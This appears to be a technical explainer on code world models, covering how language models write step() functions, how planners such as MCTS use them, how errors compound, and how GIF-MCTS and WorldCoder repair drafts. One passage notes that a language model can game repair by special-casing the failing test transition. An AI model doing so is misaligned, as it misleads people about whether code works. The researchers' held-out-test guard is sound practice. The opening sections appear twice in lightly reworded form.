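# World models written as code by language models, and planning with them

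## What is a code world model, and why have a language model write it?

A code world model is a computer program that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. The environment can be anything an agent acts in, such as a board game, a puzzle or a simulated robot, and each action produces a new situation and possibly a reward. The program is written by a language model, a neural network such as GPT-4 that generates text and source code. An ordinary search algorithm can then run the program thousands of times without using the language model, compare the outcomes of different actions, and pick the action with the best outcome.

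The idea of a world model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act for reward. There, a world model is any predictor of the environment that the agent can consult before acting. Most world models of the past decade have been neural networks.

### A small environment and its step() function

The standard way to describe an environment formally in reinforcement learning is as a Markov decision process. A small example with all the parts of one is CliffWalking, among the smallest environments in Gym (now Gymnasium), a widely used Python library of test environments. A walker starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff.

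The *state* is the walker's square, so there are 48 states. The *actions* are the four directions. The *transition function* gives the next state from the current state and the action. The walker moves one square in the chosen direction, stays in place if the move would leave the grid, and returns to the start after stepping off the cliff. Each ordinary move brings a *reward* of −1, and a step off the cliff brings −100. An *episode*, or run, ends at the goal. The agent tries to get the largest total reward. The best possible total is −13, for moving one square up, eleven to the right along the cliff's edge, and one down. A *trajectory* is a record of the states, actions and rewards in an episode.

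"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the walker got there. Without chance, the transition function is an ordinary function, s′ = f(s, a). With dice or shuffled cards, it becomes a probability distribution, p(s′ | s, a). Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, adds the condition that the agent sees the whole state. A card game with hidden hands violates this condition and needs a more general formalism.

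Gym gives every environment the same interface. According to Farama's official reference page, *Env*, `reset()` starts an episode and returns the first observation, while `step(action)` takes one action and returns the next observation, the reward, two true-or-false flags and a dictionary of diagnostic information. The flag `terminated` is true when the process itself has reached an end, such as the goal square. The flag `truncated` is true when something outside the process, usually a time limit, has cut the run short. Older code uses one flag, `done`, for both cases. Gym 0.26 split it in two, as Farama's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains, but papers on code world models often keep the single flag.

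Gym's `step()` takes no state, because the environment object keeps track of the current one. That suits an agent that is really walking the grid. A planner, though, needs to know what a move would do from squares where the walker is not standing. So Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, make the state an argument of the function:

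(ŝ′, r̂, d̂) = step(s, a)

The hats mark predictions, r is the reward and d is the done flag. For an environment without chance or hidden information, a program with this one function is a complete world model.

In an invented example, a walker moves on a grid with four columns and three rows. A wall fills the third column except for a locked door in the middle. The goal is behind the door, and a key is in the top row. The state consists of the walker's column and row, whether the walker has the key, and whether the door is locked.

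```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}
WALLS = {(2, 0), (2, 2)}
KEY, DOOR, GOAL = (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1)

def step(state, action):
    x, y, has_key, locked = state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)

    off_grid = not (0 <= target[0] <= 3 and 0 <= target[1] <= 2)
    blocked = target == DOOR and locked and not has_key
    if off_grid or target in WALLS or blocked:
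        return state, -1, False      # nothing moves, but the try costs a point

    if target == KEY:
        has_key = True
    if target == DOOR:
        locked = False
    done = target == GOAL
    reward = 10 if done else -1
    return (target[0], target[1], has_key, locked), reward, done
```

Columns and rows are numbered from zero. Suppose the walker is just left of the door without the key, in state (1, 1, False, True), and the action is "right". The target square, (2, 1), is the door. Because the door is locked and the walker has no key, `blocked` is true, and the function returns the old state, a reward of −1, and False, meaning the episode has not ended.

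For the action "up", the target is (1, 0), which is on the grid and is neither wall nor door, so execution continues to the key test, which succeeds. The function returns the state (1, 0, True, True) with a reward of −1. The walker now has the key, and the door is still locked. Three more moves, "down", "right" and "right", take the walker through the door to the goal.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) represents a state as a set of objects. A door, for example, has one true-or-false field for whether it is open and another for whether it is locked.

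### Planning inside the program

A planner is a search algorithm that tries out actions inside a world model and keeps the best it finds. On the door grid, it could try all 256 sequences of four moves, since each move has four possible actions. From the starting position above, only "up, down, right, right" reaches the goal, with a total reward of 7. On CliffWalking, the shortest route takes 13 moves, so there are 4^13, or about 67 million, sequences of that length.

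Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends its trials more selectively. It grows a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions. Each trial walks down the tree and, at every state s, takes the action a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of trials that took action a in state s. N(s) counts visits to s, N(s, a) counts how often a was tried there, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. At the edge of the tree, the algorithm adds a new state, estimates its value, often by playing random moves, and updates the averages back along the path. After a set number of trials, the agent takes the action that looks best at the root, observes the resulting state, and searches again from there. Each move down the tree and each random move takes one call to `step()`.

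MCTS needs a list of actions to branch on, but a robot joint's motor can apply any force within a range. For continuous actions like these, Dainese and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the world model and keeps the few with the highest total reward. It then fits a new distribution to those few and draws again. Over several rounds, the distribution narrows around a good sequence. The agent usually carries out only the first action and then plans again.

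Both algorithms rely on `step()` for everything about doors and cliffs, so a mistake there carries over into the plan. Without `or blocked`, the best plan in the example becomes "right, right", with a predicted total of 9. On the real grid, the walker would use both moves pushing against a locked door.

### Four ways to get a transition function

Somebody who knows the rules can write the function by hand. Programmers wrote Gym's own environments this way. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi with the help of MCTS, also started from rules its developers supplied. Handwritten code is fast and can be exact, but a programmer has to spend time writing it for every new environment, and it doesn't help an agent that meets an unfamiliar game on its own.

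A neural network can learn the function from experience. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, does this, as does the Dreamer series of agents, which practise on futures that their own network generates. Nobody has to state the rules, and the approach extends to raw images, but it takes a lot of data and training. Murphy reports that DreamerV3 trained for 17 days before it could obtain diamonds in Minecraft, and that DreamerV4 learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded play. Such a network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so nobody can look up a particular rule, such as the one for doors.

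One can also prompt a language model with the current state and an action, and use its answer as the prediction of the next state. This takes no extra training, and it works in situations whose rules nobody could write down, such as how a customer will reply to an email. But it is slow for planning. When Dainese and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo on CartPole, an environment in which a cart balances a pole, one prediction took 2.2 seconds, against 0.00005 seconds for a program. A search with 1,000 predictions would therefore take about 37 minutes with the language model and 0.05 seconds with the program. Newer models do not close a gap this large, because a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces, while `step()` performs a few comparisons and additions.

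The remaining option is to have the language model write the function once. In the words of Tang and colleagues, it "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world". If an agent consults a language model at every move, the cost is proportional to the number of moves. Tang and colleagues' agent used about 400,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers charge), or $15, to learn the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and after that it could make any number of moves without another query. The first draft of the program is often wrong, so the language model usually has to correct it using the program's failed predictions.

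The language model also has knowledge that a network trained from scratch lacks. Its training data covers keys, doors and Sokoban, so a short description and a few trajectories can be enough, while a new network would need a great many trajectories. Because the world model is code, a person can read it, notice a missing rule, or change one line when the rules change. The program that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for CliffWalking in Dainese and colleagues' experiments is 61 lines long and takes a few minutes to read.

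This approach assumes that the environment's rules can be written as code. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work with text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest checking this first when choosing a method. They recommend a program for game rules, software tools and application menus, but see no alternative to using the language model itself as the predictor for everyday common sense or the long tail of the web.

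### How errors build up

Speed and legibility would count for little if the program predicted worse than its rivals. The usual argument that it can do better concerns long predictions. A planner that looks t steps ahead feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction, so one wrong state can spoil everything after it. Suppose each prediction is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The whole chain is correct only if every link is, and the probability of that is

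(1 − e)^t

| Error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

Setting the formula equal to one half gives the number of steps after which a prediction has an even chance of being spoiled. This is 69 steps at an error of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. For a small error e, it is roughly 0.69/e, so dividing the error by ten keeps predictions usable for about ten times as many steps.

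An error of 1% per step is a generous assumption for most language models. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models with special training reached about 99% accuracy per step in tightly structured text games. Accuracy is far lower without such training. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) reported a best accuracy of 59.9% for GPT-4 on transitions where something non-trivial changes, which by the formula falls to less than 1% after ten steps. Stronger models have since been tested on harder benchmarks. On *GlobeBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 49.57% of single transitions right. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), four models imitated software one call at a time, and at most 9.8% of the runs were still exact after ten calls.

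The formula is still an idealisation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states that it assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and no recovery from an error. The paper's experiments showed that language models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task and that the models sometimes correct themselves. In planning, a wrong detail also does no harm if it doesn't affect the choice of action. I would use (1 − e)^t as a guide to how quickly errors become a problem, not as a forecast for any particular system.

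## What is a code world model, and why have a language model write it?

A code world model is a computer program that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. The environment can be a board game, a puzzle, a simulated robot, or anything else that produces a new situation and perhaps a reward after each of an agent's actions. A language model (a neural network such as GPT-4 that generates text and source code) writes the program. An ordinary search algorithm can then run the program thousands of times, without using the language model, to compare where different actions lead and pick the one with the best predicted outcome.

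The idea of a world model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act for reward. A world model there is any predictor of the environment that the agent can consult before it acts. Most well-known world models are neural networks.

### A small environment and its step() function

The standard formal description of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. CliffWalking has all the parts of one and is among the smallest environments in Gym, a widely used Python library of test environments now maintained as Gymnasium. A walker starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff.

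The *state* is the walker's square, so there are 48 states. The *actions* are the four directions. The *transition function* gives the next state from the current state and the action. The walker moves one square in the chosen direction, stays put if the move would leave the grid, and returns to the start after stepping off the cliff. Each ordinary move brings a *reward* of −1, and a step off the cliff brings −100. An *episode* is one run, and it ends at the goal. The agent tries to get the largest total reward, which here is −13, by moving one square up, eleven to the right along the cliff's edge, and one down. A *trajectory* is a record of the states, actions and rewards in a run.

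"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. The transition function is s′ = f(s, a) when nothing is random, and becomes a probability distribution, p(s′ | s, a), when the environment includes chance, such as dice or shuffled cards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, adds the condition that the agent sees the whole state. A card game with hidden hands violates this condition and needs a more general formalism.

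Gym gives every environment the same interface. According to Farama's *Env*, the official reference page, `reset()` starts an episode and returns the first observation, while `step(action)` takes one action and returns five values: the next observation, the reward, two true-or-false flags and a dictionary of diagnostic information. The flag `terminated` is true when the process has reached an end, such as the goal square. The flag `truncated` is true when something outside the process, usually a time limit, has ended the episode early. Older code uses one flag, `done`, for both cases. Gym's developers split it in version 0.26, as Farama's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains, but papers on code world models often keep the single flag.

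Gym's `step()` takes no state, because the environment object keeps track of the current one. That suits an agent that is really walking the grid. A planner, though, needs to know what a move would do from squares where the walker is not standing. So Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, make the state an argument of the function:

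(ŝ′, r̂, d̂) = step(s, a)

The hats mark predictions, r is the reward, and d is the done flag. For an environment without chance or hidden information, a program with this one function is a complete world model.

In an invented example, a grid has four columns and three rows. A wall fills the third column except for a locked door in the middle. The goal lies behind the door, and a key lies in the top row. The state consists of the walker's column and row, whether the walker has the key, and whether the door is locked.

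```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}
WALLS = {(2, 0), (2, 2)}
KEY, DOOR, GOAL = (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1)

def step(state, action):
    x, y, has_key, locked = state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)

    off_grid = not (0 <= target[0] <= 3 and 0 <= target[1] <= 2)
    blocked = target == DOOR and locked and not has_key
    if off_grid or target in WALLS or blocked:
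        return state, -1, False      # nothing moves, but the try costs a point

    if target == KEY:
        has_key = True
    if target == DOOR:
        locked = False
    done = target == GOAL
    reward = 10 if done else -1
    return (target[0], target[1], has_key, locked), reward, done
```

Columns and rows are numbered from zero. When the walker is just left of the door without the key, the state is (1, 1, False, True). The action "right" would move the walker to the door's square, (2, 1). The door is locked and the walker has no key, so `blocked` is true, and the function returns the old state, a reward of −1, and False, meaning the episode has not ended.

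For the action "up", the target is (1, 0), which is on the grid and is neither wall nor door, so execution continues to the key test, which succeeds. The function returns the state (1, 0, True, True) with a reward of −1. The walker now has the key, and the door is still locked. The moves "down", "right" and "right" then lead through the door to the goal.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) represents a state as a set of objects. A door, for example, has one true-or-false field for whether it is open and another for whether it is locked.

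### Planning inside the program

A planner is a search algorithm that tries out actions inside a world model and keeps the best it finds. On the door grid, it could try every sequence of actions. Four actions over four moves make 256 sequences, and from the starting position above, only "up, down, right, right" reaches the goal, with a total reward of 7. On CliffWalking, the shortest safe route takes 13 moves, and there are 4^13, or about 67 million, sequences of that length.

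Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends its trials more selectively. It grows a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions. Each trial walks down the tree and, at every state s, takes the action a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of trials that took action a in state s. N(s) counts visits to s, N(s, a) counts how often a was tried there, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. At the edge of the tree, the algorithm adds a new state, estimates its value, often by playing random moves for a while, and updates the averages back along the path. After a set number of trials, the agent takes the action that looks best at the root, observes the real result, and searches again from there. Each move down the tree, and each random move after it, is one call to `step()`.

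MCTS needs a list of actions to branch on, but a robot joint's motor can apply any force within a range. Dainese and colleagues use the cross-entropy method for such continuous actions. The planner draws many random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the world model and keeps the few with the highest total reward. It then fits a new distribution to those few and draws again. After some rounds, the distribution concentrates around a good sequence. Usually, the agent carries out only the first action and then plans again.

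The rules about doors and cliffs are all in `step()`, not in either algorithm, so any mistake in `step()` carries over into the plan. Without `or blocked`, the best plan in the example becomes "right, right", with a predicted total of 9. On the real grid, the walker would push against a locked door, and replanning would only make it push again.

### Four ways to get a transition function

Somebody who knows the rules can write the function by hand. Gym's own environments were written this way. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi with the help of MCTS, also started from rules that its developers supplied. Handwritten code is fast and can be exact, but it takes a programmer's time for every new environment, and it doesn't help an agent that meets an unfamiliar game on its own.

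A neural network can learn the function from experience, as in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, and the Dreamer series of agents, which practise on futures that their own network generates. Nobody has to state the rules, and the approach also works with raw images. However, it takes a lot of data and training. Murphy reports that DreamerV3 trained for 17 days before it could obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, and that DreamerV4 learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded play. The network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so nobody can look up a specific rule, such as the one for doors.

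One can also ask a language model to predict every next state by describing the current state and the action in a prompt. This can work without extra training, even in situations whose rules nobody could write down, such as how a customer will reply to an email. But it is slow for a planner that needs many predictions. When Dainese and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo on CartPole, an environment in which a cart balances a pole, one prediction took 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.00005 seconds for a program. At those speeds, a search with 1,000 predictions would take about 37 minutes with the language model and 0.05 seconds with the program. Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo do not close a gap this large, because a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces, while `step()` performs only a few comparisons and additions.

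The remaining option is to have the language model write the function once. In the words of Tang and colleagues, it "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world". When an agent consults a language model at every move, the cost grows in proportion to the number of moves. Tang and colleagues' agent used about 400,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers charge), or $15, to learn the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and then needed no further queries, however many moves it made. The first draft of such a program is often wrong, so the language model usually has to correct it using the predictions that failed.

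A language model also starts with knowledge that a network trained from scratch lacks. Its training text covered keys, doors and Sokoban, so a short description and a few trajectories can be enough for it to write a world model. A person can also read the resulting program, notice a missing rule, or change one line when the rules change. The program that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for CliffWalking in Dainese and colleagues' experiments is 61 lines long, which takes a few minutes to read.

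All this assumes that the environment's rules can be written as code. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work with text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this the first question to ask when choosing a method. They recommend a program for game rules, software tools and application screens. For everyday common sense or the long tail of the web, they think the language model itself has to be the predictor.

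### How errors build up

Speed and legibility would count for little if the program predicted worse than its rivals. The usual argument that it can do better concerns long predictions. A planner that looks t steps ahead feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction, so one wrong state can spoil everything after it. Suppose each prediction is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The whole chain is correct only if every link is, and the probability of that is

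(1 − e)^t

| Error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

Setting the formula equal to one half gives the number of steps at which a prediction is as likely as not to contain a mistake. This is 69 steps at a per-step error of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. For a small per-step error e, it is roughly 0.69/e, so a predictor with a tenth of the error can predict about ten times as many steps ahead with the same chance of a mistake.

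An error of 1% per step is optimistic for most language models. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models with special training reached about 99% accuracy per step in tightly structured text games. Without such training, accuracy can be far lower. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) found that GPT-4's best accuracy was 59.9% on transitions where something non-trivial changes, for which the formula gives less than 1% after ten steps. Newer models still make many errors on newer tests. GPT-6 Astra got 49.57% of the single transitions in *GlobeBench* (2026) right, and when four models imitated software one call at a time for *CTE-Bench* (2026), at most 9.8% of the runs were still exact after ten calls.

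The formula (1 − e)^t is still an idealisation. It assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states these assumptions and shows that real language models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes. In planning, a wrong detail also does no harm if it doesn't affect the choice of action. The formula is therefore a guide to how quickly errors become likely, but it does not reliably predict how a particular system will perform.

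By contrast, `step()` always returns the same output for the same state and action, so a program's mistakes occur at particular combinations of the two. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) point out in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* that if the program agrees with the true rules on every state that can come up, a prediction of any length is exact, because there is no error to compound. In their test on three small worlds whose rules the language model had in plain words, all 24 of the programs' 20-step predictions were exact, compared with none of 24 when a language model predicted each step. Most of these researchers work for companies, and the test features their own software framework, but the result is what one would expect from the argument for worlds this simple.

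That holds only if the program is correct, though. A program without the rule for the lock goes wrong every time the walker reaches the door without the key, and running more trials in the search will not average out the error. If a program has mistakes scattered over many states, they compound much as a neural network's would. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a program is correct. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program when it runs and respects certain declared constraints. When a small language model wrote the programs, this check accepted all of them, but none had every branch of the rules right.

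### Where the idea came from

Executable descriptions of environments are older than language models. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), from 1998, describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, to open the door, the walker must stand beside it and hold the key, and afterwards the door is open. General-purpose planning software can plan from such descriptions, and by 2023 researchers were having language models write them. Dainese and colleagues point to two limits: somebody has to supply the vocabulary of basic facts, such as "the door is locked", and a separate controller must turn the high-level actions into movements.

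Program induction starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a program that reproduces it. AutumnSynth, a 2021 system, did this in Autumn, a programming language made for the purpose. The system combined ordinary program synthesis with a small state machine that represented whatever the observations did not reveal.

In 2024 two groups replaced that search with a language model and the special languages with Python. Tang, Key and Ellis at Cornell built WorldCoder, an agent that revises its program as it explores. Dainese and colleagues at Aalto had the model write programs from a written description and about ten recorded trajectories for each of 18 environments, some with continuous actions, and introduced the name "code world model". They describe the two proposals as independent and simultaneous, though they knew of WorldCoder early enough to reimplement it for comparison. *Code World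 Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the same name for programs that model board and card games. Besides providing a `step()` function, these programs must list the legal moves, compute what each player can see, and give the odds of chance events such as a card draw.

The name has since acquired a second meaning. In 2025 Meta released a language model called CWM, short for Code World Model. Li and colleagues describe it as a neural network with 32 billion parameters, trained partly on records of running programs, that predicts what a piece of code will do without executing it. Code is the environment that CWM models, whereas Dainese and Lehrach use code as the model of a game or a robot.

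## How does a language model get from a description to a working program?

Most of the work of writing a code world model is finding and fixing mistakes in the language model's first draft. In 2024, systems organised these repairs with search algorithms that their designers had worked out in detail. By 2026, coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) were doing much of this work without such an algorithm. Both approaches use the same basic loop of drafting, testing and repairing.

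### The loop

The language model starts from a description and some recorded play. Dainese and colleagues adapted their descriptions from Gymnasium's user documentation. A description must let a reader work out what the numbers in an observation mean and how the rules operate, but it doesn't need to explain how to play well. The recorded play consists of about ten trajectories of at most 100 steps each. For most environments, five come from random actions and five from mediocre play that scored above some minimum.

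The trajectories serve as tests because they record what a correct program must return. Lehrach and colleagues, whose game programs have more functions, also test observations and the legality of actions, and check that nothing crashes.

After the language model has written a first draft, an ordinary script calls `step(s, a)` on every recorded state and action and compares the results with the record. Dainese and colleagues define the accuracy of a program as

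A = (1/N) Σ ( ⅓·1[s′ = ŝ′] + ⅓·1[r = r̂] + ⅓·1[d = d̂] )

The sum runs over all N recorded transitions, and 1[…] equals one if the two values match and zero otherwise. The next state, the reward and the done flag each contribute a third.

Suppose the first draft for the door grid in the previous section is the version without `or blocked`, which led the planner into the locked door. Out of 100 recorded transitions, three show the walker pushing against that door. For these three, the draft wrongly moves the walker into the doorway but returns the right reward (−1) and done flag (False), so each earns two thirds of a point. The draft predicts the other 97 correctly, so its accuracy is (97 + 2)/100 = 0.99. Even a program that gets every next state wrong can still score 0.67 if its rewards and done flags are right, and the done flag is easy to get right because it is False at almost every step.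 WorldCoder's stricter score counts a transition only if everything about it matches, so the same draft would score 0.97.

The next prompt to the language model includes the script's results. If the program crashed, the prompt contains the error message. If it ran but predicted wrongly, Dainese and colleagues include one failed transition, with the state, the action, the true next state and the predicted one. In the example, the prompt would show that "right" should have left the walker at (1, 1) with the door still locked, but the program moved the walker to (2, 1) and unlocked the door. The prompt also includes an instruction to explain where the code goes wrong before rewriting it.

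A language model could repair a program by just adding a special case for the transition in the prompt. In a separate experiment on competition programming problems, Dainese and colleagues guarded against this by taking the failed examples for the prompts from only half of the tests and scoring programs on all of them.

The loop stops when a program reproduces every recorded transition or the budget runs out. Dainese and colleagues allowed 50 calls to the open-weight Llama 3 70B but only 10 to the more expensive GPT-4 Turbo. WorldCoder stops after 50 rounds, and Lehrach and colleagues allowed up to 500 calls. If no program has reproduced every transition by then, the loop returns the best one so far, so the planner may have to use a program that failed some of its tests. The procedure also has to start again for each new environment, which Li and colleagues consider the main drawback of writing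 world models as code.

The system also has to choose which program to repair. Each repair produces a new program and the old ones remain available, so after 20 calls to the model there may be 20 candidates. One may be nearly right but have a last mistake that repeated repairs fail to fix, while another scores worse but needs only one correction. The choice matters because repair isn't always worth the model calls it uses. In *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, Tang, Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple repair strategies gained little over asking for a fresh program every time. The two main systems of 2024 made the choice in different ways.

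### GIF-MCTS, a search over partial programs

Dainese and colleagues call their method GIF-MCTS, for "Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search". They use MCTS first to write the program and later, in environments with discrete actions, to plan with it. In the writing stage, each node of the tree is a program, and each branch is a request to the language model.

GIF-MCTS judges the beginning of a program by having the language model write the rest, instead of using random moves as a game-playing search might to judge a position. Every node holds a complete program in two parts. The *state* is the part fixed so far, and the *rollout* is one possible completion, which the code needs in order to run. A child's state is its parent's state plus two more lines. Earlier tree searches for code used either whole programs or single tokens as nodes. With single tokens, a program of several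 hundred tokens needs a very deep tree.

The search has three kinds of request, or action:

- *Generate* gives the language model the state of a node and asks it to write the full program from there. Because the model samples its answers at random, the same beginning can lead to many different programs.
- *Improve* gives it the full program and one wrongly predicted transition, and asks for a corrected version. This can change any line, including those that the search had settled on.
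- *Fix* gives it a program that crashed, together with the error message.

A program that runs can get *generate* and *improve* requests, but one that crashes can get only *fix* requests, one after another. The root has no code yet, so it can get only *generate* requests.

To choose an action, the search starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

UCT = v + C √( ln N / (n + ε) )

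until it reaches a request that it has not made before. Here v is the value of the branch, N counts the visits to the parent, and n counts the parent's existing children *of the same action type*. The constants are C = 0.1 and ε = 1. Ordinary MCTS counts the visits to each branch separately. That would not work here, because after every request GIF-MCTS adds a new one of the same type to the parent, so there is always an untried branch. With separate counts, untried branches would keep attracting the search, and the tree would grow wider without growing deeper.

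Suppose the search has visited a program ten times, and the program has six *improve* children and two *generate* children. The second term is then 0.057 for another *improve* and 0.088 for another *generate*. The search therefore chooses *generate* unless its estimated value is more than about 0.03 lower than that of *improve*. Because C is so small, the choice depends mainly on accuracy, and the second term matters mostly when the estimated values are close.

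GIF-MCTS estimates a score for a request it has not made yet. The estimate is a weighted average of the scores that the same type of action has achieved in the whole tree and under the same parent, and GIF-MCTS adjusts the two weights by gradient descent as the search goes on. At the start, it assumes a score of 0.5 for *generate* and 0.55 for *improve*, as if it had already seen two results of each.

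A program that crashes has an accuracy of zero, so the search would otherwise never return to it, even if the only error was a missing bracket. GIF-MCTS therefore gives the crashed node a temporary value of 0.99, which practically guarantees one attempt at a fix. The value falls in equal steps with each failed attempt and reaches zero after the third. If a fix works, the node takes on the accuracy of the repaired program. The temporary values never count towards the scores of nodes higher in the tree, so the beginning of a program doesn't score well merely because its completion crashed.

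In an invented example run, the first *generate* request returns a program that crashes, so its node gets the value 0.99. This is higher than the estimate of about 0.5 for starting over, so the second call is a *fix*. The repaired program runs and reproduces 70% of the record by the accuracy formula. Its node and the crashed one both get the value 0.70, and the search passes this score up to the root. On the third call, 0.70 is still higher than the estimate for a fresh start, so the search moves down to the repaired program and chooses between a new continuation of its first lines and an *improve* request. If several attempts there score badly, the values along that path fall, and a fresh start becomes the better option.

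Dainese and colleagues tested the contribution of each action by removing it. They ran each version once on all 18 environments, with 50 calls to Llama 3 70B per environment.

| Version | Accuracy, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Without *generate* (after the first draft) | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |
| Without *improve* | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
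| Without *fix* | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.08 |

In the environments with discrete actions, all the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. The environments with continuous actions are simulated robots and similar physical systems, which need longer and more difficult programs. In these, removing *fix* or *generate* lowered accuracy a good deal, while removing *improve* lowered it only a little. Each version was run only once, so which of *fix* and *generate* mattered more could easily be due to chance.

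The weakness of *improve* is the more interesting result, since most people would think of repair as showing a model its wrong prediction. A second analysis by Dainese and colleagues supports this result. In the continuous environments, *improve* made up 35% of Llama 3's requests but only 5% of those on the path to the best program. GPT-4 Turbo reached its best programs for the discrete environments using only *generate* requests. This is partly because the search tends to use *generate* early, when there is more to gain. But many *improve* requests left the accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and Dainese and colleagues suspect that the models of the time were poor at criticising their own code.

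### WorldCoder and REx, repair as a bandit problem

WorldCoder repairs whole programs and has a much simpler rule for choosing among them. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the one that looks best. Here each program is a machine, and asking the language model to repair it uses one coin. Only a program that passes every test counts as a win. Each attempt also adds a new machine, because the repaired program can itself be repaired.

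For each program, the algorithm keeps a belief about the probability that one more repair would produce a perfect program. The belief takes the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), so a larger α moves it towards 1 and a larger β towards 0. A program that passes a share r of the tests starts with

α = 1 + C·r and β = 1 + C·(1 − r)

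where C is a constant that Tang and colleagues set to 5. To pick the next program, the algorithm draws one random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest number. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. A promising program usually wins the draw, but every other program has some chance.

With C = 5, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with Beta(5, 2), which has a mean of 5/7, or about 0.71. A program that passes 40% starts with Beta(3, 4), which has a mean of 3/7, or about 0.43. The stronger program's first draw is higher 88% of the time.

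Each failed repair adds 1 to the β of the program that the algorithm tried to repair. A success would add 1 to α, but it also ends the search, so in practice α never changes. After N failures, the stronger program has the distribution Beta(5, 2 + N), with a mean of 5/(7 + N). The table shows what happens if the weaker program stays untouched and the two are the only candidates.

| Failed repairs of the stronger program | Its distribution | Its mean | Chance that the weaker program is next |
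|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | 12% |
| 1 | Beta(5, 3) | 0.63 | 21% |
| 2 | Beta(5, 4) | 0.56 | 30% |
| 3 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 38% |
| 4 | Beta(5, 6) | 0.45 | 45% |
| 5 | Beta(5, 7) | 0.42 | 52% |

The fifth failure brings the mean below the weaker program's 0.43, and from then on the weaker program is the more likely choice. The search doesn't switch at a fixed point, since the weaker program could have won any of the earlier draws. With a larger C, it takes more failures to make the weaker program the more likely choice. With C = 20, it takes 20.

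In a real search, failed repairs also become candidates for further repair. One that scores 0 is unlikely to be chosen, because it starts at Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 0.14. But if a repair changes nothing important and also passes 80%, it starts with a fresh Beta(5, 2), and the algorithm may then use its calls on a series of near-copies. Lehrach and colleagues, who use the same rule, consider a new program for further repair only if it raises the pass rate by at least 0.01, which should keep most such copies out.

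(Anyone who implements the rule should start from the two formulas above. The REx paper prints the denominator of the mean as 2 + 2C + N, although its own distribution gives 2 + C + N, and the formula for β in Lehrach and colleagues' appendix can produce negative values.)

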